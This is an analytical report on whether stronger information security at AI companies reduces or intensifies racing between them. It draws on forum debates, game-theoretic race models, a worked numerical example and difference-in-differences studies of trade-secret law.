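# Does better security make AI companies race less? The evidence and how to test it

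## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems hold technical information that a competitor could use, including their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), algorithms, training methods, data, designs and staff know-how. Information security protects this information from unauthorised access and use. People who study AI governance usually want more of it for two reasons: to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, and to keep one country's technology from another. A less familiar argument is that firms will race less and take more care if they are confident that nobody will steal their information. Racing here means spending more or moving faster to be ahead of a rival.

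Nathan Barnard and Erin Robertson's list of open research questions, *AI governance and strategy*, puts this security claim first among three reasons why information security might matter a great deal. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 March 2024 and on LessWrong the next day. All three reasons seemed plausible to Barnard and Robertson, but they had seen no work that really tried to test any of them with case studies or historical data. They suggested starting by looking for firms that took fewer safety precautions because they feared hackers. Neither author had held a research post in AI governance, and they stated the claim in a single line without an argument. A LessWrong reader asked for the logic and wrote, "I would have thought the opposite", since such firms could spend less on security and more on development.

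The idea is older than the list. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) argued that keeping advanced hackers out of organisations working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work) could ease the competitive pressure on them. Most of the post is about how hard AI systems are to defend, and it does not explain why the pressure would ease. The idea still appears in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, which says stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and "exacerbate race dynamics".

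### From fewer thefts to more care

The argument is that better security makes theft less likely, and the firm knows this, so it expects its lead to last. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's present position. The firm therefore believes it can delay without being overtaken, and it uses the extra time for precautions, which are costly steps that lower the chance of harm, such as testing, holding back a release or paying safety staff.

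A LessWrong user posting as tlevin gave a numerical example of the middle of the chain. In it, company or country X has an AI system that can automate 90% of AI research, and enough chips to get from there to superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, in eight months at full speed. Y is behind and has a fifth of the chips. If Y steals X's weights, X's pessimistic estimate is that Y could reach superintelligence in five months. If the weights stay safe, Y needs at least another year to build a comparable system, which gives X 17 months. Since X needs eight months, theft turns nine spare months into a three-month shortfall. If the weights stayed safe and X gave half its chips to safety research, slowing progress in proportion, the work would take 16 months, and X would still finish within the 17.

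Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about states in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He writes that a lead of one to two years over China would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would give it none.

The arithmetic holds if the inputs do, but it does not show that better security lengthens a lead or that the leading firm will use the extra time for precautions. Better security lengthens a lead only if the rival would otherwise have stolen something that it could not soon have found for itself. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the time an insight stays uniquely valuable its shelf life, and note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks while others might do so for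 years. Even with a longer lead, nothing obliges a firm to use its slack for precautions, and it could work on products or on getting further ahead instead. tlevin counts on public pressure to prevent this and assumes that outsiders can see what X is doing; he worries much more about an X that works in secret and grabs for power. Having several rivals is a further complication. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model in which firms that would prefer a slower race find it hard to slow down alone.

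### Why a secure lead might be worth more racing

The opposing claim is that better security increases racing, because a lead that nobody can steal is worth more. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this by comparing two extreme cases. If anyone could copy any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so nobody would invest much except as philanthropy. If nobody could copy one, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to invest and race would be huge. The real world lies between these extremes, and each improvement in security should make racing more appealing.

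Security also lowers the value of losing. A runner-up who can copy the winner's model loses little by coming second, but one who can't copy it loses much more. The gap between winning and losing pushes contestants to race, and security widens that gap by making winning more valuable and losing worse.

*Hot Take* then raises a problem that it leaves unresolved. By this reasoning, nobody should put serious money into AGI while governments can steal the result, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round. A commenter on tlevin's post says companies build these models mainly for commercial reasons and are not much deterred by the possibility of theft, which may explain the investment. If so, the opposing claim is much weaker, since removing a weak deterrent should not add much racing. But this is also a problem for the security claim, because a firm that ignores theft when it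 decides how much to invest may also ignore it when it decides how fast to go.

The two claims can both be true. Better security gives the leader more room to slow down but also a bigger prize for winning, and either effect could be stronger. A follower gains no such room. If it was counting on copying the leader, it now has to do its own research, so it may spend more and race harder, or it may decide it can't catch up and drop out. The same improvement in security could therefore make the leader race less and the follower race more.

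### What security can and cannot keep in

Technical information leaves a firm in several ways. Outsiders break into its computers, often by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Insiders copy files or pass on secrets for money, under threat, or, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, because they believe everyone should have access to the technology. Departing staff take what they know to their next employer. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of the firm's model so that it gains some of the same abilities. They may need only an account with the service to do this.

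Departing staff may matter more than hackers in a race between companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) says that leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, so improvements in computing efficiency now spread mainly through employees switching companies. Much of this movement is lawful. Economists call all knowledge that reaches rivals without payment spillover, whether it spreads by theft, staff moves, imitation or publication. The claim that better security makes companies race less can apply only to the spillover that security stops.

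It also matters whether weights or know-how get out. A thief with a model's weights can run the model immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that an algorithmic insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, but it can then improve successive generations of models. Rival AI companies have those resources, so they would probably gain most from know-how, which is also much harder to protect than weights. The RAND team found 44 ways it could leak. The experts they consulted rated the human ones, which include recruited insiders and careless conversation, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

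The field usually measures protection on a scale from an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, SL3 organised cybercrime and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of leading state agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions". A firm can therefore be confident of preventing theft only up to some level of attacker. At SL3, for example, it can reasonably feel safe from criminal gangs and still expect a determined state to get in.

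The upper security levels are a heavy burden, and that burden could itself affect how companies behave. Protecting know-how at levels 4 and 5 can involve isolated and shielded workplaces, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against trying to keep out the most capable states, because doing so could take years of extreme focus and hobble a country's AI competitiveness. Aschenbrenner favours trying, but he grants in *Situational Awareness* that measures that slow a lab by 10% might hurt it in competition with other labs.

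So a firm may slow down only because security measures hinder its work, even if it wants to race as much as before. Security work may also compete with safety work for engineers, money and managers' attention, in which case a firm could become more secure and less careful at once. The LessWrong reader's objection applies to a different case, where a firm gains confidence at little expense (through a stronger law, say) and this frees money it would have spent on protection.

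### Differences that a test has to respect

The security claim is about confidence, so the cause it proposes is a belief. A firm's fear of theft, meaning its own estimate of how likely theft is, can differ greatly from the true likelihood. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes in *Situational Awareness*, assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of model weight theft up to December 2025. Both could be accurate, since undetected theft leaves no public record, but a firm's behaviour depends on what its leaders believe. If the security claim is right, a company that has been robbed without knowing it should behave like a secure one.

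Fear of theft is also different from fear of preemption, which is the fear that a rival will develop the technology first through its own work. Security cannot remove the fear of preemption.

Barnard and Robertson's one line is about racing, but the question they suggest for historical research is about precautions, and a firm can change one without changing the other. It can double its spending on chips to stay ahead while still running every test it ran before, or drop tests to save money when it has no close rival. Evidence that frightened firms skimp on safety would therefore support half of the security claim, but it wouldn't show whether those firms also speed up.

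Much of the writing quoted above is about states, or switches between states and firms without saying so. tlevin does distinguish them. In his example, countries fear that a rival's superintelligence will undermine their nuclear deterrent or lead to a takeover, whereas the contest between companies is "a lot less intense". The same policy can also affect the two races differently. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note of December 2024, predicts that merging the Western projects would end the racing among them but finds the implications for racing with China unclear. Aschenbrenner's margin of one to two years may be a good reason for a government to protect its laboratories, but we can infer little from it about whether OpenAI would slow down for Anthropic.

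Security can hide a company's progress as well as its methods. The user habryka, replying to tlevin, suspects that hiding progress makes races worse, because a competitor may have a decisive model and nobody can steal it to check. He imagines two equally advanced rivals who each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If that possibility is frightening enough, each invests more, sees the other do the same, and invests more again. If they had been able to see each other's progress, they could have kept their investment where it was. He compares seeing a rival's progress to knowing the size of an opponent's nuclear arsenal. tlevin answers that stealing a model to see how good it is also gives you the model, whereas counting another country's warheads does not give you any.

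In principle, a firm could keep its methods secret and still let outsiders verify how capable its systems are. One participant in the thread proposed giving rivals limited access to verify this, and habryka replied that the rivals could hardly know whether they were seeing the strongest model. He is unsure whether protecting weights makes racing better or worse on balance, but his argument implies that a security measure could reduce racing if it hides only methods and increase it if it also hides progress.

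### What each claim predicts

The two claims lead to different expectations about the same events.

| Event | Security claim | Opposing claim |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's protection improves | The leader tests longer and releases later, although it could go faster | The leader spends more on development and moves faster |
| A follower loses its chance to steal | No direct prediction | The follower spends more on its own research, because second place is now worse |
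| A firm discovers a theft or a near miss | The firm speeds up, cuts precautions, or both | The firm invests less in work that others can take |
| Theft is easy throughout an industry | Firms hurry and skimp on precautions | Firms invest little and the pace is slow |

If a leading company slows down after improving its security, that is weaker evidence for the security claim than it looks, because the burden of the security work would also slow it down. A delay caused by that burden should affect all of the firm's work, including safety testing, and should shrink as staff get used to the new rules. If the security claim is right, the firm should spend the extra time on precautions and keep doing so for as long as it feels safe. Its internal records should also show that it expected rivals to take longer to catch up before it lengthened its release schedule. If the opposing claim is right,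 documents such as budget requests or investor pitches should justify more spending by pointing to a lead that rivals cannot copy.

Some results would fit neither claim. If firms change nothing when their protection improves, then theft never concerned them much, which is one reading of the $40 billion. If a firm both spends more and tests more, each claim is right about half of its behaviour, and only a study that measured spending and testing separately would show this. A single firm that dropped a safety test because it feared hackers, the kind of case Barnard and Robertson asked for, would show that the effect can happen, but not how often it does or whether the incentive of a more valuable prize outweighs it elsewhere.

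## What formal models of races predict

Both claims depend on how much a firm gains by coming first and how much it risks by waiting. Game theorists write these quantities into equations and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. We can use such models to see which assumptions lead to which claim, but not to learn how AI companies behave. Experiments are needed to find out whether people or AI systems play race games this way. Most of the models leave out theft, so we usually have to infer what they imply about security.

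### Why a small lead is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

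A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity here is how much less a team values a rival's success than its own, and it need not involve hatred.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Success is worth 1, so this gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up does better by cutting its safety whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety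 is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 60%.

The model does not include theft, but a theft that brought the runner-up closer would reduce Δ, and the leader would respond by taking fewer precautions. This matches the part of the security claim that concerns care. The opposing claim is that theft makes coming second less bad. That would lower the effective value of e, which is in the denominator, and better security would raise it. On this reading, security makes the leader more careful only if it increases Δ by a larger proportion than it increases e. If it doubled both, the leader's precautions would not change. This is an inference from the formula, since Armstrong and colleagues treat capability and enmity as fixed.

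A thief might also join the race as another team. In the model, adding a team always increases the danger when capabilities are public.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper about races between states, finds that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, each state's knowledge of the technology grows randomly over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A laggard with little chance of winning tends to give up. A hostile and fairly capable laggard is more dangerous, because it can still win but only by taking more risk, and this may push the leader to take more risk too. In that case, the risk of disaster falls when the laggard catches up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the risk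 is lower while the laggard remains behind.

If this is right, security that keeps a capable and hostile rival just behind the leader could preserve the worst arrangement. But the result does not show that theft would make things safer. The laggard in the model catches up by learning, which also helps it deploy a given version more safely. Someone who steals an AI system's weights could gain the capability without that understanding.

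Security may also affect bargaining. *The IAEA Solution* describes a model in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader voluntarily shares other discoveries. A laggard that could steal those discoveries would have less reason to agree, so in this model better security could help the two sides avoid a race, even though it also protects the leader's advantage.

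### Hiding progress and hiding methods

Armstrong and colleagues' first results seem to contradict habryka's suspicion that hiding progress makes races worse. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability (even its own), 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

When μ is high, meaning that capability counts for much more than risk-taking, knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability cannot judge this. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close, and two teams are more often close in capability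 than both weak. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know only their own capability and 67% when they also know their rival's, so knowing the rival's capability as well makes the race safer.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a better score raises a state's chance of winning. The state with the better score always wins if decisiveness is very high, as in the original model, but a weak state has a fair chance if it is low. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

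Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. If a small advantage nearly settles the race, two states that know they are evenly matched will abandon safety, so secrecy is safer. If luck plays a larger part, they gain less by abandoning safety and become careful again, while a weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength keeps taking risks. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below.

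Espionage appears in the paper only as something that can make secrets impossible to keep, so that each state knows the other's capability. Spies take nothing that would help their own side catch up, so security against this kind of spying only hides progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik. The launch was public, the two countries were close in the race, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, hurried the American satellite programme. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so their fit with it does not test it.

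In all these models the players compete without any understanding between them. Secrecy does more damage when each rival would go slowly if it could trust the other to do the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop, after which they cannot start again. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology does not advance past a certain point in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

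Even with quick detection, every equilibrium ends in disaster when a firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm at first, because each firm loses little by waiting until the other has stopped.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model by the same economists, comes closer to the position of AI companies. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. The firms can race at full speed or pace, which means keeping capability level with safety. When the danger is low, steady pacing from a level start cannot last. When the danger is high, racing by both firms is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger,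 both racing and pacing are equilibria, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide a new model from its rival for a fixed lag before deploying it. A firm that stops pacing can now work at full speed, unseen, for the whole lag. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, that firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Pacing fails at any lag when the danger is low enough, survives only if the lag is below some cutoff in part of the middle range, and can hold at any lag when the danger is high enough.

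This supports habryka's suspicion, at least where firms are trying to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh note that an outside evaluator working inside each firm could reveal its progress before deployment, which shortens the lag. The evaluator would not need to publish the firm's methods. A firm that only tightens its security may hide both its methods and its progress, because the rules that stop staff from discussing an algorithm also stop them from mentioning how well it works. Where firms are not trying to hold back together and a small advantage would settle the race, Emery-Xu and colleagues' result still applies, and showing two close rivals how close they are could make them less careful.

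### Leaks, head starts and research effort

Economists' standard model of research leaks between firms comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's 1988 paper *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. In the model, two firms do research that lowers their production costs, then compete by choosing how much to sell. Each firm's research also lowers its competitor's costs, by a fraction β of the reduction in its own. β ranges from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where everything does.

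When each firm decides alone, it cuts its own costs through research by

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

where a is the highest price any customer would pay, A is the cost of making one unit before any research, b measures how fast the price falls as the firms sell more, and γ measures how steeply the cost of research rises. As β rises, x falls, because more of each improvement helps the competitor. With a − A = 1, b = 1 and γ = 2, each firm's own research cuts its costs by 0.29 when nothing leaks, 0.22 when half leaks and 0.14 when everything leaks. Better security lowers β, so it makes both firms spend more, as the opposing claim predicts.

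Firms can spend more on research and still improve more slowly. A firm's total improvement is its own research plus what leaks to it, or (1 + β)x. In the same example, this is 0.29 with no leak, 0.33 with a half leak, and 0.29 with a full leak. Going from a half leak to none would therefore make both firms do more research but leave both with less progress. Racing would appear to increase if measured only by research budgets, but to decrease if measured by the pace of improvement.

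The model supports the view that protected research attracts more investment. It leaves out disasters, precautions and any special reward for coming first, so it doesn't address whether a leader would use its security to be careful. Its leaks are also automatic and run both ways, whereas a thief has to choose a target and may fail.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a race between three equal AI companies during the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. One company wins a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level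 rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

In Gan's model, the companies spend half their computing power on this research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. If the prize went to a company at random, the chance would be 12%, so the contest to be fastest accounts for most of the extra risk. That share depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Each company also ignores the part of the risk that falls on its rivals, and if Gan corrects this first, the contest accounts for only about 39% of the extra risk.

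Gan does not model theft, but security plausibly makes a head start harder to erase and so more valuable. It would then increase the effect of each month of lead on a company's odds. When Gan doubles this effect, the companies devote as much computing power to research as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. Halving it lowers the share of computing power they devote to research to 8% and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. If every company published its findings immediately, no company could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is close to the case in *Hot Take* in which anyone can copy anything. Gan's companies have a further reason to slow down, however, because each one's research now advances the shared technology and raises the risk for itself as much as for the others.

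Gan's figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the value of a head start so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model's timing assumptions matter more for the security claim. The companies start level and each chooses one research share for the whole period, so none ever has a secure lead that it could use to be careful. The model therefore leaves out the mechanism behind the security claim, although it includes the one behind the opposing claim.

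*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) does include copying. An established company sells access to its AI model, and a newcomer distils a cheaper one from it, as AI companies have accused rivals of doing. The copy is always worse than the original, but it takes some of the market. If the established company can detect the copying, a large enough penalty stops it altogether, and the company can then charge monopoly prices. Protection therefore makes an existing AI model more valuable, which is the starting point of the opposing claim. But the paper fixes the quality of that AI model in advance, so the company never decides how fast or how carefully to build the next one.

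| Model | What passes between rivals | Theft | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Knowledge of each other's capability, in one condition | No | Yes |
| Stafford and colleagues | Knowledge of each other's level | No | Yes |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Knowledge of each other's capability, in one condition | Only as spying that reveals progress | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | News that a rival has stopped | No | Yes, by stopping |
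| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Knowledge of a rival's capability, at once or after a lag | No | Yes, by slowing down |
| d'Aspremont and Jacquemin | A fixed fraction of research results | Not as such, but the leak could represent it | No |
| Gan | Nothing, or every finding if all publish | No | Yes, by slowing down |
| Sen and colleagues | Outputs that train a copy | Yes, by distillation | No |

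None of these models has a leader deciding how careful to be while a rival may steal its work.

### A worked example with theft

The following example is this report's own, with numbers chosen for convenience. A leader is six months ahead of its only rival. It could deploy its system now, with a 30% risk of disaster, or spend d months on precautions first, which cuts the risk to 0.3e^(−d/3). A three-month delay reduces it to 11%. With probability q, the rival steals the leader's technical information and is then equally likely to finish at any moment within the six months. The leader counts a safe win as 1 and anything else as 0.

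The chance that nobody overtakes the leader during its delay is 1 − qd/6, so it chooses d to maximise

(1 − qd/6)(1 − 0.3e^(−d/3))

The best delay is the point at which a little more time reduces the risk of disaster by just enough to make up for the added risk of being overtaken:

0.1e^(−d/3) / (1 − 0.3e^(−d/3)) = q / (6 − qd)

The leader waits about 1.0 month at q = 0.5 and about 5.3 months at q = 0.1. The risk of disaster when it deploys falls from 21% to 5%. Its chance of being overtaken hardly changes, going from 8% to 9%, because it uses nearly all of its extra security to take more precautions. If q is below about 0.08, the leader waits the full six months, and if q is above about 0.86, it does not wait at all.

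Now go back to the time before anyone was ahead. Two equal firms compete for a prize V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined spending. If theft occurs, again with probability q, they split the prize evenly whoever won. A firm that spends x against a rival that spends y expects

(1 − q)V · x/(x + y) + qV/2 − x

In equilibrium, each firm spends V(1 − q)/4. When q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, this spending rises by 80%, from 0.125V to 0.225V. Neither firm becomes more likely to win, so each firm's expected profit falls from 0.375V to 0.275V.

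The same improvement in security therefore makes whoever leads wait longer and intensifies the contest to become leader. The example cannot show which effect matters more, because its spending on the contest changes neither the risk of disaster nor the length of the lead. But a more intense contest could also shorten the lead. With a lead of L months, the best delay depends only on the ratio q/L, as long as that delay is shorter than the lead. Cutting q to a fifth would then leave the best delay unchanged if the lead also fell to a fifth, from six months to 1.2. If the lead shrank by less, the leader would still be more careful than before security improved.

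The long delay depends heavily on theft being the only way for the rival to catch up in time. If the rival also has an even chance of catching up through its own work, at a random moment in the same six months, fear of preemption removes most of the effect. The leader then does not delay at all at q = 0.5 and delays only about 0.7 months at q = 0.1.

The example also assumes that the leader knows q and acts on it. A firm that underestimated the threat would wait too long. It also assumes that the leader would use extra time only for precautions, and that the leader considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms). A leader that minded losing less would wait longer. Finally, the example ignores the danger that a thief would rush to deploy what it stole, which would be a reason to value security regardless of how security affected the leader's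 behaviour.

The size of the rise in spending depends on the assumption that theft wipes out the whole difference between winning and losing. If the winner kept three quarters of the prize after a theft, the same improvement in security would raise each firm's spending by 27%, from 0.188V to 0.238V. In the model, the firms can also raise as much money as they want, and neither considers the risk of disaster when deciding how much to spend. A firm already at the limit of its funds or chip supply could not spend more, even if better security made the prize more valuable.

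## What firms did when the law protected their secrets better

Economists have used American court rulings to study how firms actually respond when their secrets become safer, a question the previous section approached through models. Over several decades, judges in some states gave firms a new way to stop departing staff from taking secrets to a rival, while judges in other states did not. The studies compare firms in the two groups of states.

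### Secrecy and speed in managers' own accounts

A trade secret is valuable information that others don't know and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. Industrial managers tend to rate secrecy well above patents as a way of profiting from research. In surveys, they most often name secrecy and lead time (the advantage of being first) as by far the most important ways to do this. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) cites a 2000 survey by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh as an example.

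Better security would make firms race less only if they treat secrecy and being first as substitutes. A firm that could keep its method secret would then have less need to be first and could go more slowly. But the two may be complements. If secrecy makes a lead last longer, a firm with good secrecy has more reason to seek a lead, as the opposing claim holds. The rankings cannot settle this, because managers could rate both highly in either case.

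Trade secret law gives some reason to expect secrecy and speed to be complements. A firm loses its trade secret if a rival discovers the same thing independently or works it out by taking the product apart, so a firm that relies on secrecy still has to worry about speed. To find out which view is right, we need cases in which secrecy improved for some firms and little else changed.

### A doctrine that spread court by court

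The inevitable disclosure doctrine comes close to providing such cases. It lets a court stop a former employee from taking a job at a rival if the employee could not do the job without using the old employer's secrets. The old employer does not have to show that the employee has disclosed anything or intends to.

The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*. William Redmond managed sports drinks at PepsiCo and in 1994 accepted a job at Quaker, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. He had not signed a non-compete agreement, and had promised Quaker in writing not to disclose anyone else's secrets. But the court thought he would inevitably draw on what he knew of PepsiCo's prices and plans, and in December 1994 it barred him from the job until May 1995.

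The protection can last longer than five months. *Protection of trade secrets and capital structure decisions* (Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues, 2015) describes an Ohio case from 2000 in which the court kept a Procter & Gamble executive out of a competitor's haircare business for three years. He had signed a non-compete agreement, and the court used the doctrine to justify enforcing it. Procter & Gamble's managers had testified that the competitor could otherwise copy the company's planned products without doing any research or testing.

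When the secret concerns a firm's unreleased product, the ban typically lasts until the release. A firm that delays therefore does not automatically lose its protection, which is close to the situation that the security claim describes.

Klasa and colleagues checked whether the doctrine keeps people from moving to rivals. They used a US Census Bureau survey that interviews the same people every few months, and followed about 26,500 people in management and related jobs between 1983 and 2011. In states without the doctrine, 3.2% moved to a rival of their employer. The doctrine cut the chance of such a move by 1.4 percentage points, or 44%, so more than half of these moves still happened. It had no effect on moves to firms in other industries, as we would expect if the law was responsible for the drop.

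Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because it divides firms into groups without the firms choosing their group. A firm's own security spending would be much harder to learn from, because firms with the most valuable secrets probably spend the most on security and may also grow faster for other reasons. State laws are better evidence, but companies can lobby for them. Klasa and colleagues argue that a judge who sets a precedent is mostly responding to the facts of one dispute, and that firms rarely anticipate the change.

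Over the five trading days around a ruling that adopted the doctrine, shares of firms in the state rose 0.55% to 0.70% more than market movements would predict. They had not moved unusually in the preceding 30 trading days. Investors apparently had not expected the ruling and thought it made the firms more valuable.

The doctrine differs from the kind of protection the security claim is about. It doesn't stop hackers, and it blocks some job moves by people who would never have betrayed a secret. Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, call it a more insidious threat to workers' mobility than the contract clauses that regulators were then trying to ban. But the doctrine is still relevant to theft between companies, because chief executives in a survey cited by Klasa and colleagues named former employees as the greatest source of risk to their firms' proprietary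 information.

California and many other states reject the doctrine. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets each state make this choice, according to the legal blog Written Description (2018). The rulings therefore provide little direct evidence about AI companies based in California.

### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Suppose firms in one state grew by 7% a year before its courts adopted the doctrine and by 10% a year afterwards. The doctrine, an economic boom or both could have caused the rise of three percentage points. To separate the two effects, a researcher looks at similar firms in states whose law did not change. Suppose their growth rose from 6% to 7% over the same years. If the boom would have added one point in both places, the doctrine added the other two.

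This difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. The first group's faster growth at the start does not affect the estimate, because only the changes enter the calculation.

With many states and years, researchers do the same with a regression:

y = βD + firm effect + year effect + controls + error

Here y is the outcome for a firm in a given year, such as its sales growth. D is 1 if the firm's state has the doctrine in that year and 0 if not. The firm effect accounts for everything about a firm that stays the same over time, and the year effect accounts for whatever happens to all firms in a year. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the doctrine. States adopted the doctrine at different times, so a firm can be in the comparison group one year and in the affected group in a later year.

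The method relies on parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no court had ruled. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups were already drifting apart before the ruling. They can also look at states that later abandoned the doctrine, where the effect should reverse.

### Protected firms grew faster

Nguyen, Pham and Qiu (2023), in *Proprietary Knowledge Protection and Product Market Performance*, applied this method to 10,198 American companies between 1980 and 2016. After a state adopted the doctrine, annual sales growth at firms headquartered there rose by 2.3 percentage points more than at comparison firms. This is a large effect, since the median firm in the sample grew by 7.1% a year. But the estimate is imprecise. It is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere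 from almost zero to about 4.5 points.

The checks mostly supported the result. The two groups did not diverge in the three years before adoption. When courts abandoned the doctrine, growth fell by about 1.7 points. Firms in neighbouring states that had not adopted the doctrine showed no similar rise, which makes a regional boom an unlikely explanation.

Small firms gained 4.4 points and large ones 2.1. Firms that had appeared more recently in the database gained 3.7 points, while older firms gained 0.7, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These firms are small or young only relative to other companies listed on the stock market, and the data leave out most start-ups.

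Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern by how investors fund new firms. An investor who cannot easily judge a young company may promise more money only if the company first earns a good profit. A rich competitor can then cut prices or copy the company's idea until the profit disappears and the investor stops funding it. If the idea is safe from copying, the company can promise its investor more and is more likely to survive the attack. In line with this, small firms issued more new shares over the two to three years after adoption, while large firms did not. Among firms with little access to debt markets, the doctrine most helped those whose rivals had strong credit ratings. About 1.4 to 1.8 more companies per state also went public in the year after adoption.

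In the previous section's worked example, better security could not increase the spending of a firm that had already run out of funds. But if investors will put more money into ideas that nobody can take, better security raises the firm's spending limit as well as the value of the prize. The finding therefore supports the opposing claim that better security makes companies race more, particularly for newer companies that depend on outside money.

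One test comes close to measuring fear of theft. American companies describe their main risks in their annual reports, and Nguyen and colleagues used a count of the sentences in each report about the risk of losing skilled staff. The doctrine raised sales growth by about three percentage points more at firms with above-average counts than at other firms. So the firms that seemed more worried about losing staff responded more when the law made it harder for people to leave. But the sentences cover skilled staff in general, and a firm can worry about losing good engineers without fearing for its secrets.

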